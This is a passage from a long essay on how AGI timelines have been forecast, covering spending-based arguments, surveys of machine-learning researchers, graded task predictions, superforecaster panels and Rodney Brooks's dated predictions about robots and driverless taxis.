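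The Human Brain Project, a more recent case, began in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1.2 billion over ten years and the aim of simulating a human brain. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists protested that the plan was premature and too narrow. After a change of leadership, the project concentrated on shared data and research tools, and it ended in 2023 without producing the simulation. Blue Brain closed a year later, so two of the four largest AGI projects in the 2020 survey have shut down.

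Levin and Maas explain such failures with the idea of a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. If the US government had spent 40% of GDP on nuclear weapons in 1932, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935, because physicists did not yet know what the parts of the problem were. By 1942 they did, and more money could speed up the work. Levin and Maas called this stage the runway. In 2020 they thought AI had most likely not reached it, partly because rich companies were not yet investing as if it had.

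The failed programs committed large sums to one theory of intelligence before smaller experiments had shown that it worked. OpenAI instead increased its spending in steps. GPT-2 had more than ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and each step worked well enough to justify the next. This is evidence that the problem's surface area had grown by about 2020, at least for improving language models. It is harder to say whether the same approach leads to AGI, and a company could still spend a trillion dollars and find that it does not.

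### Would a big AI improve itself more slowly?

Goetz's last claim depends on how an AI would become superintelligent. He assumed that the first human-level AI would be about as smart as a person however much hardware it needed, because its builders would keep trying and their first success would be only slightly better than their last failure. If it ran on a desktop computer, it could spread to a million machines, become much smarter by brute force and only then redesign itself. If it already filled Google's data centers, it would have little room to expand. It would have to improve its own algorithms, which would require being smarter than the people who had just built it.

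A commenter who wrote software at Google was not reassured, and argued that an AI with all of Google's servers would be better placed than any human team to discover a version of itself that runs on a desktop. Goetz replied that the AI would need time to shrink itself that far, because adding machines is routine but fundamental improvements to an algorithm come only every ten years or so. He conceded that a big AI might take off earlier, but he expected people to have more warning.

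Deep learning undermines Goetz's assumption about size, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. A company that trains a human-level AI in a giant data center could immediately run many copies there, and a stolen copy could run on a small number of rented machines. Part of the obstacle remains, because a copy would still need a giant data center to train a much larger successor. Goetz was also wrong about how slowly algorithms improve. The 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain is an improvement of about 2.5-fold per year, although much of it appears only at large scale.

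He may still be right that AGI would come with warning and not as a surprise from someone's basement. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that leading developers thought machines were starting to speed up their own development. They said so publicly while the process was still at an early stage.

### From a price to a date

Goetz's argument gives no date. He supposed that AGI would come within thirty years and asked who would build it. Getting one from the size of the project takes the same kind of division as an argument from compute trends, with money in place of FLOP. Let K be the cost of the necessary hardware, S the amount the largest project spends on hardware in a year, and g the factor by which that spending grows annually. The time until one project can pay for AGI out of a single year's budget is

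years = log(K / S) / log(g)

If spending tripled every year from the $12 million that Sutskever wanted for equipment in 2017, his $10 billion would be affordable after 6.1 years, in 2023. If AGI really costs $1 trillion, the wait would be 10.3 years, until late 2027. At that growth rate, a 100-fold error in the price moves the date by only about four years.

But spending can't triple every year forever. Suppose it reaches $1 trillion a year and then grows at 3%, about as fast as the world economy. If AGI costs ten times that much, spending would take 78 years to reach the required level, instead of about two if it kept tripling. Better chips and algorithms would shorten the wait by lowering K, but rising budgets would help much less than before. A forecaster who expects AGI from a giant project therefore needs to know whether investors or governments will pay what it costs, and neither Goetz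 nor OpenAI's founders had a reliable way to estimate that cost.

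## The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

The arguments covered so far each came from one person or a few colleagues, whereas Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed the machine-learning field for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the previous year's NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, to avoid drawing a disproportionate number of replies from people with strong views about AGI. Respondents were somewhat less senior and less cited than non-respondents, but neither seniority nor citations predicted the dates people gave.

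The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom had earlier asked experts about machines that could work in most professions as well as a typical person. Their median respondent gave even odds that such machines would exist by a date between 2040 and 2050.

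Each of the 2016 respondents supplied three points on a curve, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's points and then averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to success within t years, the group's forecast is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The average forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061, 33 years later than Shane Legg's forecast. Respondents disagreed widely. The average forecast reached 50% after 30 years among those who had been undergraduates in Asia and after 74 years among those who had been undergraduates in North America.

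### Forty-five years or 122

A smaller group of respondents, asked about jobs instead of tasks, estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their averaged forecast reached a 50% probability only after 122 years, in 2138.

These answers can't both be right, because a machine that beats people at every task can also do every job, so all jobs should become automatable no later than machines master all tasks. The answers about individual occupations were just as strange. North Americans thought it would take about 124 years to automate the work of an AI researcher, fifty years longer than they thought it would take machines to beat people at every task.

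Grace's team repeated both questions in later years, and the gap never fell below sixty years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, say they don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. The instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption appeared only in the question about tasks. People who got the question about jobs had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to name one of the last occupations to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles to automation. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about when the machines would be possible.

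The forecasts also depended on whether respondents received probabilities and filled in years, or received years and filled in probabilities. In the 2023 survey, people who filled in years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and people who filled in probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace's team had no evidence about which form was more accurate, so they averaged the two.

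In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a review of the survey for the magazine *Asterisk*, Alexander suspects that many respondents had never considered the question and made up an answer on the spot. Their replies about full automation look improvised, since the median respondent gave it a 10% chance within exactly 50 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 200. But 39% of respondents said they had thought a lot or a great deal about when such machines would arrive, so a lack of prior thought probably explains these answers only in part.

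Averaging the respondents' curves hides some of their disagreement. The averaged curve for full automation reached 10% after 20 years, although the median respondent put that point at 50 years. Most respondents saw almost no chance of full automation by 2036, and a minority who gave very early dates supplied most of the 10%. That figure could therefore be misread as agreement on a small risk of rapid change.

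### Ten tasks, ten years later

Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower tasks, and the predicted dates for many of them have now passed. Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023, with the help of other judges, and thought the researchers had got the pace "just right". By his count, their dates were too early for six tasks and too late for six. He was especially impressed by their prediction that AI would write passable high-school history essays in 2023, the year he thinks it managed to.

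That example is weaker than it looks, because the median in the published paper, which combines both forms of the question, is 2026. Alexander's figures apparently come only from respondents who filled in years, who tended to give earlier dates. By the published medians, at least ten of the eleven tasks he counts as achieved by 2023 were achieved on time or early. The table below uses the published medians and extends the grading to December 2026.

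| Task | Median forecast | When it happened | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | about right |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023–24 | about right |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 | 3 years too late |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2023 | 3 years too late |
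| Produce a song that passes for a particular artist's | 2027 | arguably 2025 | slightly too late |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam math competition | 2050 | 2025 | 25 years too late |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2026, for the most part | about 33 years too late |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 2034 | still open | not yet due |
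| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | not clearly achieved | at least 4 years too early |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2019 | not by 2023 | at least 4 years too early |

Some of these dates are matters of judgment. In 2024, researchers found that GPT-4 made about as many translation errors as junior professional translators, who are comfortably better than an untrained bilingual. In a large survey in late 2025, 97% of people could not reliably tell AI-made music from human music, but the original task was harder because the song had to fool experienced listeners who knew the artist. Go remains open because the task allows only as many practice games as a top professional has played, perhaps 50,000, and AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million against itself.

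The mathematical results are much harder to dispute. In November 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam, on which the best student had scored 90. A few months earlier, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's hundreds of solved problems followed in 2026. A strict judge could say the research-mathematics task has not been fully met, because it required the machine to work alone and choose its own theorems, whereas people posed these problems and Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Even allowing for that, the survey's forecast was off by more than thirty years.

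Overall, the researchers did well on language and code, but they expected physical work too soon and mathematics decades too late. Moravec's landscape had placed theorem proving among the easier tasks for machines and hand-eye coordination among the hardest. The researchers of 2016 expected the reverse, predicting that machines would master laundry 28 years before the Putnam. They may have ranked tasks by how few people can do them. How easily a machine can practice a task would have been a better guide. Practice is easy when a computer can check the results, as with proofs, and hard when a person has to step in after each mistake, as when a robot drops a shirt.

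The missed forecast for Angry Birds should be judged somewhat leniently. Grace's team asked when each task would become feasible, and in the 2023 survey they clarified that this meant when one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Few labs cared about Angry Birds, so AI's failure to master it may reflect a lack of interest. That doesn't explain laundry, because several well-funded robotics companies have been trying hard to automate it.

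### The same questions in 2022

In the summer of 2022, Grace's team asked a new sample of researchers the same questions. Three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Alexander's judges ruled that it satisfied five of the tasks. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years. They also predicted that in 2027 a computer would become good enough to win the World Series of Poker, although one had reached that level in 2019. Alexander found almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) between the order in which the researchers expected AI to manage the tasks and the order in which it did.

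Alexander's explanation is that people express how hard a problem feels as a number of years. They say easy tasks are about three years away, medium ones five to ten, and very hard ones fifty, whatever the year. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would not have moved if forecasters had stuck to their dates, and it would have moved six years if they had always named the same number of years. So about half of each answer seems to have been habit. "Five to ten years" happened to be a good guess for essays and simple code in 2016, but it was a bad one by 2022, when AI could already do those things or was about to.

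### Always twenty years away

Similar habits appear in predictions made long before the survey. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala searched a database of 257 AI predictions going back to the 1950s and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Experts and non-experts alike most often placed it 15 to 25 years in the future, and recent predictions looked much like old ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to live to see it.

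If people keep predicting that AGI is twenty years away, they will eventually be right. If it arrives in 2030, everyone who said "twenty years" in 2010 will have been right and everyone who said it in 1970 will have been forty years early, though both groups may have had equally poor reasons. The mathematician I. J. Good, who expected a machine as intelligent as a baby by 1978, guessed about twenty years in 1959. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, which was still 24 years away.

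AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) says that errors in the analysis have put in doubt the finding that experts do no better than anyone else. Even if the finding holds, it may be because laypeople repeat what experts tell them. The page also suggests why the 2016 survey produced much later dates than Armstrong and Sotala's collection. People who volunteer a prediction in public tend to be optimists, and a prediction of AI in twenty years is more interesting to publish than one in eighty. AI Impacts estimates that these effects together shift median predictions earlier by up to a few decades.

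The 2016 survey avoided much of that bias because its answers were confidential and most of its respondents had not chosen to be known for their views on AGI. Their predicted dates were still too late for essays, simple code and mathematics, and about right for translation. A careful reader in 2016 would have corrected for the optimism of volunteers by moving the dates later, which would have made the forecasts for those skills less accurate.

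### "They have been wrong before"

Many people argued that AI researchers had repeatedly promised human-level machines and failed to deliver, so the next promise deserved little attention. Muehlhauser tested this argument in 2016 by reading the old predictions in their original context.

He found real overconfidence, mostly between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. But some of the most famous examples are weaker evidence of it than their reputation suggests. Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do" comes from a discussion of which jobs people would keep, and he thought they would keep many. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting average human intelligence in three to eight years.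 Minsky denied having said it, and the article describes a robot doing things it could not do.

After about 1973, few experts suggested that human-level AI might arrive soon. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems for business. Muehlhauser found no survey on the question between 1972 and 2005, and the largest group in the 1972 survey had answered "more than 50 years". People remember a series of broken promises, but there was one period of overconfidence in a small community, followed by a long period with little such discussion.

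This matters because repeated failures count for less when they share a cause. Suppose a skeptic starts with even odds between two possibilities. Either experts who predict AGI within twenty years are right 60% of the time, or they are right 10% of the time. After three independent failures the odds in favor of the better experts are

(0.4 / 0.9)³ ≈ 0.09

which leaves about an 8% chance that they are worth listening to. If the three forecasts came from friends with the same theory, they amount to roughly one failure. The odds are then 0.44, and the chance is 31%. In this example the skeptic should still discount the next forecast, but much less.

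The argument also works only if forecasts err in one direction, and they no longer do. Researchers predicted dates that were too late for essay writing in 2016, for ChatGPT's abilities in 2022 and for mathematics in every round. Someone who distrusts experts because of their record should now expect errors in both directions, which is a reason to widen the range of dates but not to shift it later. This doesn't make the early skeptics wrong. Muehlhauser guesses that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the most substantial critic of the 1960s, would have persuaded him at the time. But Dreyfus relied on specific objections to the methods then in use, not on a count of failed predictions.

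### How researchers changed their minds

The survey's date for high-level machine intelligence barely moved in six years, even as deep learning improved, which suggests that aggregated opinion does not respond smoothly to evidence. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported 2059, later corrected to 2060, against 2061 in the first survey. AlphaGo Zero, the transformer, GPT-3 and the first programs that wrote useful code all appeared between the two surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that recontacted some of the original respondents. They expected several near-term milestones sooner than before, but their date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change could easily be chance. Even so, there is little sign that progress on particular tasks affected forecasts for high-level machine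 intelligence.

The estimated date for AGI then moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The estimate for full automation of jobs moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Yet the dates for the 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven of them moved later. If respondents based their AGI forecasts on the abilities AGI requires, these dates should have shifted by roughly similar amounts. ChatGPT seems to have changed the mood of the field much more than its expectations of what machines would do next.

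The researchers continued to underestimate progress in mathematics. In 2023 they expected AI to solve "long-standing unsolved problems" such as the Millennium Prize problems in 2050. In the 2024 survey, the median date for solving a problem of this kind was about 2054, as Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, even though AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces that survey's results with the words "sooner than we thought". The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was solved less than two years after that survey.

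Individual researchers have explained their forecasts better than any survey has. Irpan (2020), who worked on robot learning at Google, updated his forecast for AI that matches people at 95% of economically valuable work in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*. He had previously given a 10% chance by 2045, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. In 2020 he moved the first two dates to 2035 and 2045. He called the numbers a gut feeling, but he identified the specific beliefs that had failed.

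One of them was about data. In 2015 most successful systems learned from examples that people had labeled by hand, and Irpan expected the supply of labels to limit progress. A 2017 study of image classifiers implied that the right model size grows with the amount of data raised to the power 0.573. A tenfold larger model would then need

10^(1/0.573) ≈ 56

times as many labeled examples, and soon no one could afford enough people to produce them. GPT-3 avoided the problem by learning from ordinary text that nobody had labeled. Irpan also raised his estimate of how much of the progress toward AGI would come from computing power, from 50% to 65%. And he decided that he had judged future research by the tools of 2015, although tools improve too. Ten parts of the process that each get 1.26 times better make the whole ten times better.

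In 2009, Scott Aaronson told Yudkowsky that human-level AI could plausibly take thousands of years, and he thought of this as an admission of ignorance. In a 2023 post, he concluded that he had demanded evidence for predictions of dramatic change but not for the assumption that things would stay the same. Someone who has no idea when AGI will come must give some probability to the next ten years as well as to the next thousand.

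Aaronson also recalls thinking in 2014 that somebody should train a chatbot on all the text on the internet. He assumed the experts had a good reason for not doing it. In a comment on the same post, Misha Belkin, a machine-learning theorist, wrote that in 2010 theorists thought they understood learning fairly well, and that their theory made such progress look impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. Aaronson deferred to experts whose confidence came from a mistaken theory. Outsiders who defer to experts will share their errors, which is a serious problem for anyone who plans to rely on the average expert.

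### Superforecasters and the 2026 panel

The fault may lie in asking people who know about AI but have no particular skill at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting mainly political and economic events. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar 2023) reports that the superforecasters had to explain their reasoning and could earn prizes for it. Their median date for an advanced AI that could pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests was 2060, while the median for the tournament's experts was 2046.

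More effort and better incentives did not make the answers consistent. In a follow-up survey, only 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years, which is almost the same period. Framing can have far larger effects. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an earlier study by the institute in which people put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages, but 750,000 times lower when they answered as "1 in X" and were given examples of other rare events.

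The Forecasting Research Institute's permanent panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that members spent a median of 44 minutes per survey, compared with about 12 for the 2016 survey. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the April and May 2026 round, defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

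News reports tend to leave out the "if". The experts' answers imply only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%. The experts put 50% at 2050 and 75% at 2065, so 62.5% falls halfway between, in about 2057. Combining medians is rough, and waiting for a majority of the panel to agree could add some delay. Even so, the result is only four years earlier than the first survey's 2061, although the standard is easier because it leaves out physical work.

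The panel also underestimated short-term AI progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd, who joined the panel in 2025, reports that he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. Most members predicted less, but AI reached 94% by September. In his review of the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment by 2026.

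Others have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined one-year forecasts from a group of mostly junior AI professionals and found that the median was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Half of this group expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their accuracy is at least some evidence for favoring them over the superforecasters, but it doesn't prove them right about 2030, because people who follow benchmark scores closely should be good at predicting next year's scores whatever they believe about AGI.

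### What averaging can and can't fix

The usual case for asking many people is that their mistakes cancel. Suppose each respondent's date is typically off by σ years and the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If individual errors had a standard deviation of 20 years and were independent, the average of 352 forecasts would be off by about one year. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average would be off by about 11 years, and asking ten thousand people would hardly help. The confidence interval in the 2023 survey was narrower than the year before, but Grace's team attributed this to the larger sample, not to greater agreement among respondents.

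Researchers' errors about AI are correlated because they read the same papers, work with the same tools and hear the same news. In 2017 a separate survey by Toby Walsh got median dates of 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists, close to the 2057 that a comparable calculation gives for Grace's respondents. Grace and colleagues took this agreement as a sign that their result was robust, but it could equally mean that all three groups shared the same assumptions.

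Prominent forecasters also tend to revise their timelines in the same direction at the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* found that they mostly brought their dates forward in 2023 and 2024, pushed them back in 2025 and brought them forward again in early 2026. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all moved their forecasts for an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to 2027. The most aggressive of them had previously given even odds of such an AI before 2029. They were responding to a new estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of AI. Because they all relied on this estimate, their agreement adds little evidence beyond it.

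## Rodney Brooks and the case that deep learning lacked something essential

Unlike the researchers in the 2016 survey, who answered confidentially and mostly without giving reasons, Rodney Brooks published his dates under his own name and explained them. Brooks is a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On January 1, 2018, he published tables of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) starts from the observation that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread once someone has shown that it works.

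Brooks gave no date for AGI. The closest prediction in the tables is for a robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does, which he did not expect before 2050. His doubts about deep learning were part of a wider argument that the method lacked something essential to intelligence and that AGI was therefore far away. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the software engineer François Chollet made the most careful versions of that argument before 2020.

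### Four speeds

In the August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people make bad forecasts because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds. A new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to produce a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can spread within months. Large-scale deployment takes twenty years or more even for software, and longer for machines. Reshaping the world economy takes over fifty years of continuous deployment. Someone who sees an impressive demonstration and expects the economy to change as fast as the hype spreads will be decades early.

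Brooks's example of slow deployment is the self-driving car. He first heard a talk about one driving on a freeway near Munich in 1987. He rode in a predecessor of Waymo's taxis in 2012, and in 2026 Waymo's fleet was still tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco alone.

This is a good guide to the physical economy, and is consistent with the view of the forecasters who expected little effect on growth or employment by 2026, but it works less well for software that people can use through a website. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users less than three years after its release. When a reader asked whether generative AI was shortening the cycles, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different.

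Only the speed of research directly affects when AGI will first exist, because a laboratory could build it long before most businesses use it. Estimates of that speed depend heavily on the starting point. Brooks counts from the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, and says language models were sixty years in the making. But GPT-3 came three years after the transformer, which was introduced in 2017. A forecaster in 2018 who knew that research takes decades still had to work out how many of those decades had already passed.

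### What "no earlier than" rules out

Brooks used three labels for his predictions. "NET 2030" means something will happen no earlier than 2030, and "BY 2030" means it will happen by then. "NIML" means "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050.

A NET prediction can fail only if the event comes early. If nobody ever builds a robot that can help an elderly person wash and get out of bed, "NET 2028" will remain correct. Only five of the fourteen rows in Brooks's AI table include a BY date, so slow progress could prove him wrong only on those five. The format is reasonable for a skeptic, whose main claim is that advances won't come soon, but a long list of correct NET predictions is weak evidence that the forecaster knew how long anything would take.

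Brooks sometimes treats these dates as estimates. In a mid-year review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) described his dates of 2030 and 2035 for home-robot products as "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated the technology. But a lack of progress can't make a "no earlier than" date wrong. He meant that he had been too optimistic, which is a fair criticism of the estimates behind the dates.

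| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular press reports that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | right | wrong on a strict reading |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | right | right about the date, wrong about "beyond" |
| Conversational agent with long-term context | lab 2023, deployed 2025 | too optimistic | mostly right |
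| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | NET 2026 | right | right |
| Robot that helps the elderly with several physical tasks | NET 2028 | right, called early | almost certainly right |
| AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | open | open |
| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | open | open |

Whether the prediction about the press came true depends on what counts as a match. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) judged that reporters had not quite reached the tipping point. A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) decided that they had, citing an *Economist* article headlined "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in". But reporting on AI's limitations is not the same as announcing the end of an era. The article also appeared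 in June 2020, within weeks of GPT-3, which was a very bad time to give up on deep learning.

Brooks is harder on himself than necessary about his prediction of a conversational agent. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, says language models still need some form of episodic memory and probably continuous updating. But the agent he predicted only had to keep long-term context and not easily fall into repeated patterns. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations, which meets at least the first condition. The gap he describes is real, since looking up old conversations is not the same as learning from them. Shane Legg also lists learning a job over time among the things AI can't yet do.

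Brooks's predictions about machines matching a mouse, a dog and a child are still open, but their order already looks like a poor guide. He expected machines to progress through roughly the same levels of intelligence as animals, reaching a dog's abilities after 2048 and a young child's later still. Instead, an AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis while no robot can replace a dog. Anyone who used Brooks's order to judge when machines would do intellectual work would have been badly misled.

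### Is a language model "beyond deep learning"?

Brooks is proudest of his 2018 prediction that the "next big thing" would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that somebody had already published papers about it. *Rodney Brooks' most recent views on LLMs* (2024), a post on the blog New Savanna, reproduces his claim that he was right. He argued that large language models became the next big thing in 2023 and that the key paper, on the transformer, dated from 2017, though he admitted to some luck.

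The timing does deserve credit. Suppose that big things arrive at random at a steady rate, and let q be the chance that none arrives in a given five-year period. The chance that the first one after 2018 comes in the second five years, not the first, is then

q × (1 − q)

This is never more than one in four, whatever the rate, so a guess would have missed at least three times in four. But the calculation favors Brooks, because he did not say in advance what the big thing would be and chose it afterward.

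The "beyond deep learning" part of his claim was wrong, because language models are deep neural networks. Brooks himself writes that they are built on the same kind of network that transformed computer vision in 2012, with many more layers, and his essay on the four speeds places them at the end of the same sixty-year line of research. He expected something to replace deep learning, but a much larger and better-organized version of it emerged instead.

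Brooks did not recognize the next big thing early, either. In January 2021 he saw no real candidates for it, and he listed GPT-3 among the year's "overhyped stupidities". He agreed with a colleague who had likened GPT-3 to a ouija board, in which people see whatever they wish. A reader asked him to address how transformers improved with scale and why GPT-3 could do arithmetic that nobody had specifically taught it. Brooks responded by defending his claim that researchers had essentially invented such systems in 1956. Two years later he thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

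The date is also late if it refers to the technology. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and 2023 is when the public and the press agreed that language models mattered. Brooks's wording, "generally agreed upon", allows this, but then he was predicting opinion about AI rather than what AI could do. He was wrong about the mood after that. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes him warning in January 2024 that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might be "just around the corner". OpenAI and Anthropic alone have since passed $100 billion a year in combined revenue.

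### Driverless taxis and the people who help them

Brooks's taxi predictions are hard to grade because he and the companies disagree about what "driverless" means. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer arbitrary pickup and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He still refused to mark the prediction wrong because people in remote offices help the cars, which he calls "watered down autonomy".

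Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that a car in an unclear situation sends a question to a remote agent and can accept or reject the agent's advice. The agents don't steer the cars, and they don't watch them continuously. In February 2026 about 70 were on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars that gave over 400,000 rides a week. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that only a special US team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped car.

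Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars ask for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies it questioned refused to say. Brooks says the figure is believed to be once every few miles. Waymo's numbers at least give an upper limit on the work involved. Seventy agents supply 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours of work a week, so the average for each ride is at most

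11,760 hours / 400,000 rides ≈ 1.8 minutes

Those cars drove about ten miles per ride, including the miles between passengers. If each car sent a help request every three miles, agents could spend only about half a minute on each request, even if they were all busy all the time. Brooks's figure is therefore possible, but a human taxi driver works for the whole trip, so Waymo has removed most of the human labor from driving. The total leaves out cleaners, mechanics and the gig workers who get about $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

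Remote help still matters for safety. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent so many requests for confirmation that some waited in the road and blocked intersections.

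Brooks argues that cars that need such help do not reach "level 4", the industry's term for driving without a human backup in a limited area. But the 2021 edition of the engineering standard that defines the levels treats remote advice as separate from driving and allows it at level 4. His better objection is that Waymo chooses where to stop and rarely drops him at his own door. The prediction's wording includes "arbitrary" pickup and drop-off points, so he has some grounds to call it unfulfilled.

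But Brooks has weakened his main defense. He had also predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and in mid-2026 he decided to count services with remote help when judging that prediction. This was generous, because it made the prediction easier to prove wrong. By the same standard, the service he expected no earlier than 2032 arrived in 2024, apart from the quibble about exact stopping places.

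He will probably be right about the 50 cities, though by a smaller margin than he expected. He thought Waymo would grow from five cities to ten in 2026 and argued that it could not then grow fivefold in a year. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the total at 14 by September 2, though *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) had already counted 15 in August. To reach 50 by the end of 2027, Waymo would therefore have to multiply its number of cities by about three and a half.

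Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026), far too many to call the service a demonstration. Nearly half of its miles carried no passenger, which makes it harder to turn a profit. In October, Waymo opened its service to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026). The cars also keep running into situations their designers did not prepare for. Waymo issued a recall in June after several cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026).

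Brooks's forecasts about self-driving cars held up better than the industry's. He keeps a list of twenty predictions that were circulating in 2017, mostly from executives. The dates for eighteen have passed, and by his count none came true on time. Anyone who believed the executives would have been surprised every year until about 2023, while Brooks's readers would have been surprised mainly by Waymo's growth since then.

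### Marcus's ten limits

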